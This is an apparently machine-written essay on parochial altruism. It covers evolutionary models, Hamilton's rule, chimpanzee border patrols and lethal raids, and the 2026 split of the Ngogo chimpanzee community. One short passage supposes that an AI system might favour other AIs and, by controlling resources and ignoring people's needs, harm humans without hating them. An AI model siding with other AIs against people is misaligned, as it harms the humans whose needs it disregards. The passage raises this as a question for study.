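# Parochial altruism: care within the group, hostility towards outsiders, and what it suggests about kindness in AI

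## What parochial altruism means

Parochial altruism is the pairing of costly help for one's own group with hostility towards other groups. A villager who risks death raiding the next valley so that people at home will be safer or better fed does both at once. Biologists, economists, anthropologists and psychologists all study parochial altruism, partly because humans take both behaviours to extremes, making sacrifices for companions who aren't relatives and fighting wars. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Choi and Bowles (2007) defined altruism as benefiting fellow group members at a cost to oneself, and parochialism as hostility towards people outside one's own ethnic, racial or other group. They used "parochial altruism" for the combination of the two.

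The term also refers to the hypothesis that helpfulness and hostility evolved together because groups that had plenty of both defeated groups that didn't. The behaviour can exist even if this hypothesis is false. Pisor and Ross (2023), in *Parochial altruism*, object that some writers treat the term as a synonym for human relations between groups in general, when the data show that the combination of helpfulness and hostility varies a great deal between individuals, situations and groups.

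### Help, favour and harm

Altruism has a biological sense and a psychological one. In biology, an act is altruistic if it raises another individual's expected number of offspring and lowers the actor's own. The motive is irrelevant, so an animal that warns others and so draws a predator towards itself may be acting altruistically even if it has no intention of helping them. In psychology, a person acts altruistically when they want another's good for its own sake. A seventy-year-old who gives a kidney to a stranger for the stranger's sake is altruistic in this sense, though the gift doesn't affect how many children the donor has.

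Whether an act is a sacrifice depends on what the actor would have gained by doing something else, and in war that is hard to work out. A fighter who survives shares in any victory. Choi and Bowles included this benefit in their model and still classed the fighters as altruists, because each would expect more offspring by staying out of the fight, even allowing for the greater chance of defeat. Such calculations are seldom possible in real conflicts. In the supplement to *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, Ross and Pisor (2025) report the objection that supposed parochial altruists may benefit from what they do, and concede that it may be impossible to know in advance whether joining a conflict is strictly altruistic. Where no one has shown a net loss to the actor, "parochial cooperation" is the safer term, and *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*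 (2022) uses it for that species.

An individual's in-group is the set of others it treats as its own, and its out-group is everyone it treats as an outsider. In-group favouritism means treating members of the in-group better, with or without any wish to harm outsiders. Most parents, for example, favour their own children and bear the neighbours' children no ill will. Out-group hostility means accepting a loss, or running a risk, in order to harm outsiders. Biologists call this kind of harm spite, and Ross and Pisor side with critics who want to keep it separate from altruism. They classify helping companions as altruism and attacking outsiders as spite, even when the attack happens to benefit the companions.

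Ross and Pisor measured these acts separately in two rural communities in Colombia. They showed each participant photographs of the other adults and ran three games. In the first, the participant could keep a stack of coins or place them on any of the photographs. In the second, each photograph had a coin on it, which the participant could leave or take. In the third, the participant could pay 1,000 pesos to cut someone else's payout by 4,000. People gave away about three quarters of their coins on average at both sites, while the median participant paid nothing to reduce anyone's payout. These figures cover all recipients, both in-group and out-group. Giving more coins to people from one's own ethnic group shows favouritism, while paying to reduce the other group's payouts shows hostility, and a person can do either without the other.

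Outside such games, the motives are harder to tell apart. Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, points out that taking part in a conflict often both helps one side and hurts the other, so the act alone does not show whether the person is motivated by love of the in-group or hatred of the out-group. Refusing to help can also express hatred, which makes hostility easy to miss.

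Researchers don't use the term consistently either. Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr used the phrase in a title, *Parochial altruism in humans* (2006), the year before Choi and Bowles did. By parochialism they meant a preference for favouring one's own ethnic, racial or language group, which involves no hostility. Böhm's definition in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict* (2016) covers both people who merely don't help outsiders, which he calls weak parochial altruism, and people who harm them, which he calls strong. Two studies can therefore both report parochial altruism when one found favouritism and the other found attacks. The strict sense, altruism towards the in-group combined with hostility towards the out-group, is the useful one, and either half alone has a plainer name.

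### Four types

Choi and Bowles's model treats altruism and parochialism as separate traits. Each individual is either an altruist or not, and either parochial or tolerant, which gives four types. The table shows the payoffs for a generation in which two groups meet peacefully, using the model's standard settings. In this example, half of one's own group are altruists and half of the other group are tolerant.

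| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Pays to help the group, is hostile to outsiders, and will fight them. Payoff: 0 | Pays to help the group and deals peacefully with outsiders. Payoff: 0.013 |
| **Not an altruist** | Is hostile to outsiders but pays nothing for the group and will not fight. Payoff: 0.010 | Pays nothing for the group and deals peacefully with outsiders. Payoff: 0.023 |

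An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally, so the altruist gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. If half the group contributes, every member receives 0.01, whether or not they contributed. A tolerant individual also gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, of whom there are 13 in this example, while a parochial individual gains nothing from them. A parochial altruist therefore loses both by helping the group and by being hostile to outsiders.

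The tolerant altruist looks after their own people and trades happily with the next village. The parochial non-altruist despises the next village but would do nothing to defend their own. In the model, non-altruists never fight, however much they dislike the enemy, because they will not risk death for the group, so hostility leads to war only when it is combined with altruism.

There is some evidence that the two traits are separate in real people too. *Parochial Altruism: Pitfalls and Prospects* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) describes experiments by Corr and colleagues in which people's general willingness to cooperate did not predict how strongly they favoured their own group, and different personality traits predicted the two. The experiments measured favouritism in laboratory games, which is far milder than war, but the results are evidence against treating parochial altruism as a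 single disposition.

### How a costly trait can spread

If helping others lowers a person's chances of surviving and having children, natural selection should make it less common. Darwin described this problem in the 1874 edition of *The Descent of Man*. He wrote that the bravest men, who came to the front in war and risked their lives for others, would on average die in larger numbers, and that a man who gave his life for his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his character. He thought it unlikely that natural selection within a tribe could make such men more common.

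In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton answered part of the puzzle. Hamilton's rule, as *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016) sets it out, is that a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*. The cost to the helper, *c*, and the benefit to the recipient, *b*, are both counted in offspring, and *r* is relatedness, or how much more likely than chance the two are to share a given gene variant. Suppose a variant leads a bird to help at her full sister's nest. As a result, she raises one fewer chick of her own and her sister raises three more. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, and the variant spreads. If she helps a half-sister, with a relatedness of one quarter, *rb* is 0.75 and the variant declines. The helper raises fewer chicks of her own in both cases, but the relatives she helps also carry copies of the variant,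 and the full sister's extra chicks carry enough copies into the next generation to make up for the loss.

Relatedness is measured relative to chance. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (2022) gives it as *R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*), where *Q* is the probability that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the variant and *Q̄* is the same probability for two random members of the population. If *Q* is 0.6 and *Q̄* is 0.5, relatedness is 0.2. Group-mates who are not family can therefore count as related if they are more likely to share the variant than two random members of the population are. If *Q* is 0.4 instead, relatedness is −0.2, and an act that loses the actor one offspring and the victim ten satisfies the inequality, because −0.2 × −10 is 2, which is greater than 1. Selection can therefore favour harming dissimilar individuals as well as helping similar ones,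 although relatedness this far below zero is unusual in large populations.

Biologists disagree about how much Hamilton's rule explains. According to Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up. Later versions drop this assumption by redefining cost and benefit as statistical quantities. In a simple model, Okasha and Martens found that the redefined cost did not match what an experimenter would measure by changing the behaviour and observing the result. This doesn't matter in a simple case like the sisters, but it might in a war, where one more fighter may change nothing or decide the outcome.

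Darwin's own answer was selection between groups, in which a trait becomes more or less common because some groups grow, survive or conquer more than others. Suppose one tribe of ten has eight helpers and another has two, so that half of all the people are helpers. Helpers do worse than others within each tribe, and after a generation their numbers have fallen to seven and one. Then the more helpful tribe wins a war, and its descendants, in the same proportions, fill both territories. Now 14 people in 20 are helpers, even though the share of helpers had fallen within each tribe. Darwin wrote that high morality gives an individual little or no advantage over others in the same tribe but gives the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes, "and this would be natural selection." For helping to spread this way, the gain between groups has to exceed the loss within them, and migration reduces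 that gain by making groups more alike.

### From Darwin's tribes to a name

This arithmetic doesn't require the winners to hate anyone. A helpful tribe might outgrow its neighbours just by getting through droughts better. The Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner made the bluntest claim that kindness within a group and hostility towards outsiders belong together. In *Folkways* (1906), he distinguished the "we-group, or in-group" from everybody else, the "others-groups, out-groups". Sumner held that peace inside the group and war outside it are "correlative". In his account, war makes peace at home necessary because a quarrelling group fights badly, and the closer and stronger the neighbours, the fiercer the fighting and the tighter the discipline on each side. He also popularised the word "ethnocentrism" for the habit of putting one's own group at the centre and rating all others by it.

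Sumner supported this with many examples of peoples who call themselves simply "men" or look down on foreigners, which he said he had selected from a larger collection. A list of proud and warlike peoples cannot show that peace within a group rises and falls with war outside it. Showing that would also require examples of groups that were peaceful both internally and with outsiders, or quarrelsome in both. Sumner also wrote that relations with outsiders are relations of war "except so far as agreements have modified" them, and that kinship, marriage and trade could tie several groups together, which somewhat weakens his general claim.

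A century later, Choi and Bowles gave the pairing its lasting name, parochial altruism, and put the idea in a form that others could test. In their simulation, care within the group and hostility towards outsiders could spread together, but neither could spread alone. They had no evidence that genes for such behaviour exist, and they noted that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override human parochialism.

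### Whether a mind cares, and about whom

Darwin had already noticed that having a conscience does not determine what it will approve. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers" and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, yet they would still have a sense of right and wrong. He also observed that animals' social feelings extend only to members of their own group, never to the whole species. He thought human sympathy could widen. Once it had spread from the tribe to a nation of strangers, he argued, only "an artificial barrier" kept it from extending to all nations and races, and concern for animals came later still.

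This history has led writers on AI to ask whether an AI system that learned or evolved something like kindness would include humans in its circle of care, meaning the set of beings whose welfare it values as an end in itself. An AI might also care about no one. We can learn little about that possibility from ants and chimpanzees, because they come from lineages in which helping had already evolved. They are more useful for studying where the edge of the circle falls, what shifts it, and what happens to those outside it. Favouritism is also different from hostility. An AI that favoured other AIs could harm people without hating them if it controlled things they needed and gave their needs no weight.

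## Chimpanzees: border patrols, raids and killings

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, and chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. A chimpanzee group, or community, lives in a territory that overlaps with its neighbours' at the edges. Males stay for life in the community where they were born, while most females move to another one in adolescence. The whole community is rarely in one place. Its members travel in parties that form, merge and break up during the day, which biologists call fission–fusion. A chimpanzee from a community of about a hundred may therefore be feeding alone when a large party of neighbours finds it.

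### How a patrol goes

For *Boundary patrols and intergroup encounters in wild chimpanzees* (2001), Watts and Mitani followed 52 patrols at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, from 1996 to 1999. They saw a patrol roughly every ten days. The Ngogo community, which later split in two, was then the largest described, with at least 144 members. It had 24 adult males, compared with an average of about seven in 11 other communities.

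A patrol begins when some of the males in a party set off towards the border and others follow. A few stay behind or soon drop out. Patrols at Ngogo had 3 to 27 members and averaged 13, about nine of them adult males and most of the rest adolescent males. Females rarely joined. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, by contrast, adult females joined 57% of 38 patrols. When one Taï group had no adult male for three years, its females kept patrolling and confronting neighbours, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. Males and females at Taï share the same range and have more chance to form bonds. *Group dominance increases territory size and reduces neighbour pressure in wild chimpanzees* suggests that this and a low risk of infant killing make females there more willing to defend the range.

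Chimpanzees are usually noisy, but on patrol they go quiet. They walk close together in single file and usually don't eat. Now and then they stop and sit or stand in a tight cluster, looking and listening. They inspect nests where other chimpanzees have slept and places where others have eaten fruit, and sometimes they sniff the ground. Bakic-Pawlak and Wigby's *The Origins of Human Cooperation Through Intergroup Relations and Their Mechanisms* describes research showing that chimpanzees rest on high ground more often near the border than in the middle of their territory, which lets them hear neighbours from further away. The patrollers relax only when they are well on the way home.

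Most patrols meet nobody. The Ngogo males heard or met neighbours on 19 of the 52 patrols, usually only hearing them, and attacked on seven. Arizona State University's *ASU-led study shows how working together on patrols benefits chimps* (2017) gives similar figures, with a 30% chance of contact and violent fights on 10% of patrols. It also reports that patrollers' cortisol and testosterone levels were about 25% above normal, so the animals are tense even when they meet nobody.

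### When a party attacks and when it retreats

The seven patrols included eight attacks, because one party attacked twice. In three attacks, the males charged about and chased the strangers without touching them. The other five involved physical violence. Watts and Mitani saw no adult or adolescent males among the victims, and those they could identify were females, some with young. Twice the patrollers found a mother alone and killed her infant. In attacks on adults elsewhere, one or more males typically held the victim still while the others bit and beat it.

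Other patrols ran away. Once, a patrol of three adult and three adolescent males heard pant-hoots (loud, long-distance calls) from males of the community to the north. The patrol sat and waited. Ten minutes later the northern males attacked, and the patrol fled towards the centre of its own range.

The anthropologists Manson and Wrangham proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis in 1991 to explain this mixture of violence and caution. Because chimpanzees travel in parties of changing size, a large party sometimes meets a neighbour who is alone or nearly alone. Several attackers can then kill at little risk to themselves. Each killing weakens the neighbouring community, and the attackers' community can come to dominate it, which may bring more food, more mates and greater safety. The hypothesis predicts that chimpanzees will attack when they greatly outnumber the other side and hold back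 when they don't. If it is right, a raid involves much less sacrifice than the tribal fighting Darwin described.

Researchers have tested the prediction by playing the recorded pant-hoot of a male from another community through a loudspeaker to simulate a lone outsider. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reviews these experiments and reports that only parties with at least three adult males reliably approached. In another set of playbacks, parties with three or more adult males called back, while those with fewer kept silent. The chimpanzees were also more cautious when they heard an unknown voice than when they heard a familiar neighbour, so they can evidently tell callers apart.

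Researchers combined playbacks with mathematical models and estimated that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to 1. The review cites the three-male threshold as support for this ratio, but the two match only roughly, since two males already outnumber a single caller 2 to 1 and pairs still tended to hold back. They may have been allowing for silent companions of the caller, but the experiments can't show whether they were.

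The evidence from patrols at Ngogo is similar but weaker. Patrols that approached or attacked had a median of 13 adult males, compared with 9.5 for those that fled or avoided contact. With only 19 encounters, the difference was not statistically significant. The size of the other party also matters, and observers often couldn't see how big it was. The largest patrol, with 19 adult and eight adolescent males, fled when it heard what sounded like a big party to the west.

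### Do people cause the killing?

Across all study sites, most chimpanzees killed by other communities have been adult males and infants, with a few adult females. A 2006 calculation, covering nine communities in five populations, put the death rate from these attacks at between 69 and 287 per 100,000 chimpanzees a year. At those rates, a community of 100 would lose a member to its neighbours about once every 3.5 to 14.5 years. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes this death rate as comparable to that from killing between groups in human societies that live by hunting, gathering or small-scale farming. Only about a quarter of encounters between communities involve physical contact.

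In *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023), the anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that the killing results from human disturbance and is not a normal part of chimpanzee life. Felling forest can crowd communities together, and at Gombe in Tanzania researchers once handed out bananas, which drew many chimpanzees to a single spot. Either could make the animals fight more. Power made a related case in 1991, describing chimpanzees as egalitarian and relying heavily on early fieldwork at Ngogo that recorded no patrols. Watts and Mitani replied that the Ngogo chimpanzees were not yet used to people at that time, so nobody could have followed them on a patrol.

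Wilson and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees kill more where people have disturbed them more, and found that measures of human impact did not account for the differences in killing rates. Their 2014 paper, *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, used records of 152 killings within and between 18 chimpanzee communities. Observers had seen 58 of these killings and inferred or suspected the rest. Communities with more adult males, and populations living at higher density, tended to kill more. Attackers greatly outnumbered their victims, by a median of eight to one, as the imbalance-of-power hypothesis would predict.

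This is good evidence against disturbance as the main explanation, and Ngogo adds to it. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* that the Ngogo chimpanzees kill often, yet their forest is relatively undisturbed and no human settlement borders their territory. Killings also occur in other regions. Martínez-Íñigo, Baas and colleagues (2021) reported them from Gabon in *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, and *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* describes the first killing that observers had recorded in a savannah community, in the Issa Valley in Tanzania.

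Other human influences are harder to rule out. A community that researchers follow is used to people, while its neighbours often are not. If the neighbours are afraid of the observers, they may not stand together, and the studied community will win fights it might otherwise have lost. The review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* raises this possibility and calls for more work on it. People can also change population density by clearing forest or killing chimpanzees, so finding more killing at high density does not show how the density arose.

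Density doesn't fully explain the killings either. Western chimpanzees kill their neighbours less often than eastern ones do, and killing at Taï was rare even when the forest held more chimpanzees than it does now. One explanation is that Taï chimpanzees spend more time in large mixed parties, which gives neighbours fewer chances to catch one alone. Nobody has recorded a killing between communities at two western sites, Bossou in Guinea and Fongoli in Senegal, but this is weak evidence of natural peacefulness. The Bossou chimpanzees live among human settlements, and observers have never seen them meet another community. The Fongoli chimpanzees live at low density in a very large range and may seldom meet their neighbours.

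### What the attackers gain

Between 1998 and 2008 the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the north-east of their territory. In 2009 they moved into the area where those 13 had lived. Mitani, Watts and Amsler reported in 2010 that this had enlarged the territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%. They showed that killing could be followed by a gain in land, but not that the land led to more offspring, which natural selection requires.

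Wood and colleagues compared births and infant deaths before and after the chimpanzees expanded their territory. They started the second period eight months after the chimpanzees began using the new land, to allow for the length of a pregnancy. Females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. Accounting for the number and ages of the females, the researchers estimated that a female was about 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year after the expansion (95% credible interval 1.3 to 4.0). The probability that an infant would die before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. They calculated that a female who lived to 50 would raise 2.2 offspring to the age of three under the earlier conditions and 7.4 under the later ones.

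They also looked for other explanations. Female chimpanzees conceive again sooner after losing an infant, so a run of infant deaths can raise the birth rate, but infant deaths had fallen. Several good fruit years could have had the same effect as new land, but monthly records showed no rise in the proportion of trees in fruit after the expansion.

The study still covers only one community and one expansion, with no comparison community that did not expand over the same years, so some other change, such as less disease, could have contributed. The estimate for infant survival is also very uncertain. Infants' risk of death was an estimated 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.5 to 21.5 times. After the expansion, mothers had more food and there were fewer hostile males nearby to kill their infants, and the comparison cannot separate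 these two benefits of killing neighbours.

Work at other sites supports parts of the sequence. Females at Gombe had more young when their community's territory was larger, though that study did not trace changes in territory to killings. Some females from a defeated Gombe community joined the victors, but a larger territory there did not generally bring in more females, so food looks like the more dependable gain. At Taï, Lemoine and colleagues compared each community's breeding records with the pressure it faced from neighbouring groups. Females went longer between births when pressure was high, and infants were less likely to survive if pressure had been high during the pregnancy. Females in communities with more adult males had shorter gaps between births. Killings are rare at Taï, so neighbours seem able to reduce each other's breeding without much killing, perhaps through lost feeding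 ground or the stress of repeated intrusions.

### What holds a patrol together

A larger territory feeds everyone in the community, including males who never patrol. Patrollers walk further, eat less and risk injury, and males who stay behind may mate with females while the patrollers are away. Each male would therefore seem to do best by staying at home while the others patrol, but if every male did this, nobody would patrol. Economists call this a collective action problem, and the males who leave the work to others are free riders.

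One answer is that some males gain more than others. In a 20-year study at Ngogo, *Group augmentation, collective action, and territorial boundary patrols by male chimpanzees*, Langergraber, Watts and colleagues (2017) found that males with more offspring in the community were more likely to patrol, as expected if patrols protect infants. But some males with no offspring also patrolled often, so Langergraber and colleagues favoured an explanation that biologists call group augmentation. A male spends his whole life in one community, so if patrolling helps it to grow and keep its land, he may benefit years later, when he has offspring to feed or needs companions in a fight.

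Free riding also seems less common than the theory predicts. At Gombe, 23 males each joined an average of 74.5% of patrols, and *Correlates of individual participation in boundary patrols by male chimpanzees* reports that males who had held the top rank joined no more often than those who never did. At Ngogo, the average patrol included only 39% of the adult males, but many of the others were elsewhere when the patrol set off. Watts and Mitani found that males who were present at the start joined 77% of the time. The two males who refused most often were old, and the third was the long-time top-ranking male, who was losing his position to a rival and may have wanted to avoid being out with him.

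Males at Ngogo also patrolled most with the males they groomed, hunted with and sided with in quarrels. All three associations remained after Watts and Mitani controlled for how often each male patrolled, but they were weak (partial correlations of 0.10 to 0.17) and only just statistically significant. Males may choose to patrol with their allies, but patrolling together may also be how two males learn to trust each other.

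The evidence from Taï is more direct. *Group-level cooperation in chimpanzees is shaped by strong social ties* analyses encounters between communities from 1997 to 2018, counting as participants only the animals that actively approached and engaged the neighbours. Both males and females were more likely to take part when a maternal relative or a close companion did, and this was not just because such pairs spent more time together. Hamilton's rule could explain the effect of relatives, but it explains the effect of companions less well, because many of them were unrelated. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests reciprocity as the explanation for companions, since a chimpanzee is less likely to desert a partner who grooms it, shares meat with it and supports it in fights within the group.

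### Oxytocin and the effect of an outside threat

Part of the mechanism may be hormonal. Oxytocin is a hormone that helps mammal mothers bond with their young and plays a part in bonds between adults. Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin reactivity during intergroup conflict in wild chimpanzees*, measured it in the urine of Taï chimpanzees. Levels rose in both sexes immediately before and during border patrols and encounters with neighbours. A rise before any fighting can't be a reaction to the fight. The chimpanzees also kept together more than usual at these times.

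*Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (Triki, Daughters and De Dreu, 2022) connects findings of this kind from fishes, birds and mammals. It proposes that oxytocin and its equivalents increase both concern for the in-group and willingness to defend it. If so, a single chemical would link both parts of parochial altruism.

The chimpanzee measurements don't establish that. Nobody gave the Taï chimpanzees oxytocin or blocked it, so the rise may accompany cooperation without causing it. Oxytocin also appears to play a similar part when chimpanzees hunt monkeys together. *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* describes hunting parties as closely resembling border patrols, with the animals moving slowly, quietly and close together. Hunters differ mainly in that they often stay well inside their own territory and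 watch the treetops. Oxytocin may therefore have more to do with coordinated, risky work than with enemies.

Field observers can't easily tell whether an outside threat makes a group more cohesive or whether a cohesive group seeks out its neighbours. In *Uniting against a common enemy*, Brooks, Onishi and colleagues (2021) therefore created the threat themselves, working with 29 captive chimpanzees in five groups at a sanctuary in Japan. They played the pant-hoots of unknown males in one session of the day and crow calls in the other. After about half an hour, keepers brought food in two bundles, each small enough for one animal to hold, to give the chimpanzees something to quarrel over.

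The strangers' calls disturbed the chimpanzees, which scratched and groomed themselves more and played less. They also moved closer together, and their odds of being in a more distant category were about half as high (odds ratio 0.52). They groomed each other more at first, but this wore off over the days of the experiment. When the food arrived, the odds that a chimpanzee would behave aggressively were about a quarter of what they were after crow calls (odds ratio 0.27), and the odds that it would play were about three times as high. Brooks and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a threat draws a group together or stress makes its members quarrel, and the results mostly favoured the first.

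Brooks and colleagues had no recording of a familiar chimpanzee for comparison, so they could not completely rule out that any pant-hoot would have had the same effect. They thought this unlikely, because their chimpanzees heard each other's calls every day and because earlier studies had linked the calls of familiar neighbours to more aggression within the group. The groups were also unnatural, since three were all male and two had a single male each, and the animals had never competed with another group as adults. But observers at Taï have seen something similar in the wild, where males were less aggressive towards each other on days when the community patrolled or met its neighbours.

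In some other primates, an outside threat can increase aggression within the group. Capuchin monkeys fight more among themselves when they see aggression from a neighbouring group, and two species of macaque become more aggressive towards their companions after meeting or hearing outsiders. In chimpanzees, the experiment shows only that a threat increases tolerance for a while. The animals also groomed, played and shared space without a threat, so their friendliness does not depend on having an enemy nearby.

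### Why "cooperation" and not "altruism"

Lemoine and colleagues combine these findings into a model in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. In the model, repeated contact, with the help of oxytocin, builds ties between group members, whether or not they are related. Those ties make members more likely to join the group in confronting neighbours and less likely to desert. Groups that bring more members win more encounters, and so lose fewer births and infants to outside pressure. Competition with neighbours also strengthens both the ties within the group and the hostility towards outsiders. Evidence supports some of these links, but others remain untested.

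Unlike Choi and Bowles's altruists, who lose by fighting, the chimpanzees in this model know every companion personally and can expect help from those they help. This works only in small groups, as Lemoine and colleagues acknowledge. No one can keep up such ties with thousands of strangers, so an army would also need some other basis for cooperation.

They avoid the word "altruism" because they know of no evidence that any non-human animal sacrifices itself in conflicts between groups. They think mutual benefit, or plain self-interest, probably explains most participation. The rest of the chimpanzee evidence is consistent with their caution. Attackers choose victims they can overpower, and males stay in their community for life, so a male who patrols has years to share in what the community gains. Nobody has shown that patrolling leaves a male with fewer offspring over his lifetime.

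Some cases come closer to altruism. Bakic-Pawlak and Wigby mention reports of chimpanzees that were out of danger but ran forward to defend a companion whom neighbours were attacking. A rescuer takes a real risk for another's benefit, but if the companion is a relative or an ally who would do the same in return, the rescuer may not lose by it over a lifetime. Lemoine and colleagues note that the same doubt applies to human fighters. Using different words for the two species may therefore exaggerate how much they differ.

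It is also unclear how much of this humans inherited. Lemoine and colleagues argue that, in the simplest history, the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had the roots of parochial altruism, and bonobos, which are less hostile to outsiders, later lost them. That requires one loss, whereas separate origins in humans and chimpanzees would require two gains. A difference of one step is weak evidence, and Lemoine and colleagues concede that the question may never be answered. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* also leaves open whether the similar rates of killing in chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers come from a shared ancestor or arose separately.

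## The Ngogo split: when group-mates become outsiders

In April 2026 the primatologist Aaron Sandel and colleagues reported in *Science* that the Ngogo chimpanzees, who had earlier killed many of their neighbours, had split into two communities, and that one was now killing members of the other. Attackers and victims had spent years in the same group, so this case, unlike raids on neighbouring communities, can show what happens to old ties when a group's boundary moves.

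### From one community to two

Research at Ngogo began in 1995, and for the first twenty years the chimpanzees there were a single community, which grew to about 200 animals. It contained two loose sets of companions, which the researchers call the Western and Central clusters. According to *When Former Friends Become Enemies*, about 29% of the chimpanzees changed cluster from one year to the next, and 44% of infants born between 2004 and 2014 had parents from different clusters. If chimpanzees in two clusters of equal size mated without regard to cluster, the figure would be about 50%, so the clusters were hardly a barrier to mating.

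On 24 June 2015, Sandel was with a party of Western chimpanzees when they heard others nearby. In Michigan Public's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* (2026), he recalls that the Western chimpanzees went quiet and touched each other for reassurance, as if they were hearing outsiders. The two parties would normally have met and mixed, but this time the Western chimpanzees ran and the Central ones chased them. The clusters then avoided each other for six weeks, which nobody had seen at Ngogo before.

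The separation took about three years. Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), a blog summary of the study, gives the sequence. Western males first patrolled against the Central cluster in 2016, accompanied by two Central males. Central males began their own patrols in 2017. That year, Western males badly injured the Central cluster's top-ranking male, who had belonged to the Western cluster before 2014. By then the two ranges overlapped no more than those of unrelated communities, and the middle of the old territory had become a border. A few Central females and infants still joined Western chimpanzees in fig trees until 2018. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* counts 83 chimpanzees in the Western group that year and 107 in the Central group.

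The killing began only then. The first known victim was Errol, a young Central male. Nicioli reports in *Chimpanzees in Uganda are in a 'civil war'* (2026) that five Western males who had been feeding in a fig tree attacked him near the middle of the old territory. From 2021 the Western chimpanzees killed infants too. *Data from: Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026) reports 24 attacks over seven years, which killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Observers saw 20 of these killings and inferred the other four.

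The real toll is probably higher. Another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without having shown signs of illness, and Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports at least two more attacks on Central males since the study's data ended in 2024. Pulse Uganda's *World researchers stunned as Ugandan chimpanzees launch vicious ‘civil war’ in Kibaale* cites a Reuters count of 28 confirmed deaths, including some in 2025 and 2026. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports that, even without counting the missing males, the researchers put the death rate at about 3,376 per 100,000 Central chimpanzees a year. That is three or four deaths a year in a group of 107, and more than 30 times the median rate for other chimpanzee populations.

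### How the researchers dated the break

Observers in a forest see only a few chimpanzees at a time, so the researchers reconstructed the community's relationships from samples. *Learning to Fuse Temporal Proximity Networks* (He, Sandel and colleagues, 2025) describes how, for two or three months a year, an observer followed one adult male for an hour, then switched to another. Every ten minutes the observer noted which chimpanzees were within two metres of the male and which were within five. The observer also recorded who groomed with him and who was in his party (within about 100 metres). The records span 24 years and cover 219 chimpanzees, including 77 males whom observers followed directly.

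Sitting beside another chimpanzee is a stronger sign of a bond than being in the same party. To decide how much stronger, He and colleagues searched for the weights that made each year's network of relationships most like the next year's. Being within two metres of the followed male received 10.6 times the weight of sharing a party, and grooming received 10.7 times. They used only data up to 2012 for this step so that the split could not influence the weights, since observers had noticed major changes from 2014.

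An algorithm then sorted each year's network into clusters. Modularity measures how separate the clusters are. It is the share of ties that fall inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. With two equal clusters, chance would put half of all ties inside them, so if 90% are inside, modularity is 0.4. At Ngogo, modularity jumped in 2015, and three statistical methods each identified that year as the sharpest change in the record. *Social learning community detection with nonlinear interaction* (2026) ran a different algorithm on the 2015 network, which divided it along the same line as the community's later split.

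All these analyses use the same observations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The ranging data are a better check because a separate team collected them, following the chimpanzees daily, year-round, from 2012 to 2022. These data show that the two sides had moved into largely separate areas by 2017.

The chase in June probably resulted from a division that had already begun. The yearly networks can't date the break to a day, but the first cluster made up entirely of males who would end up in the Western group appeared in 2014, and the last infant with parents from opposite sides of the split was conceived in March 2015. *Female chimpanzees avoid inbreeding even in the presence of substantial bisexual philopatry*, another study of the Ngogo community, also describes the split as gradual.

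### What might have caused it

Many primate groups split when they become large. *Social patterns underlying a new group formation in olive baboons* attributes many of these splits to competition among females for food. Competition among males for mates seems to be a less common cause, except perhaps in species where males stay in their birth group, such as chimpanzees.

Ngogo had nearly 200 members, including about 30 adult males, which may have been more males than any one of them could stay on good terms with. But the group was already unusually large in the late 1990s and stayed together for more than fifteen years afterwards, so size alone can't explain the timing of the split. A food shortage is a less likely cause, because the forest is rich in fruit. Sandel told Mongabay that his initial hunch was that the chimpanzees were not short of food, though researchers are still studying the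 question.

The deaths of chimpanzees who linked the clusters fit the timing better. Five adult males and one adult female died in 2014, and the five made up more than a tenth of the community's adult males. Jacob Negrey, one of Sandel's co-authors, says in Larson's *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'* (2026) that these males had strong ties throughout the community. But Sandel also says the researchers still need statistical methods to identify which individuals matter most for holding the network together. Until then, the claim that these deaths weakened the community's ties is an informed judgement from people who knew the animals.

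Competition among males is harder to assess. A male called Jackson displaced the top-ranking male in 2015, and such changes often bring more aggression. But the top-ranking male was also losing his position when Watts and Mitani studied Ngogo in the 1990s, and the community stayed together. A respiratory epidemic in January 2017 killed 25 chimpanzees, including one of the last Western males who still associated with the Central cluster. The epidemic came too late to start the split, but it may have removed one of the last obstacles to it.

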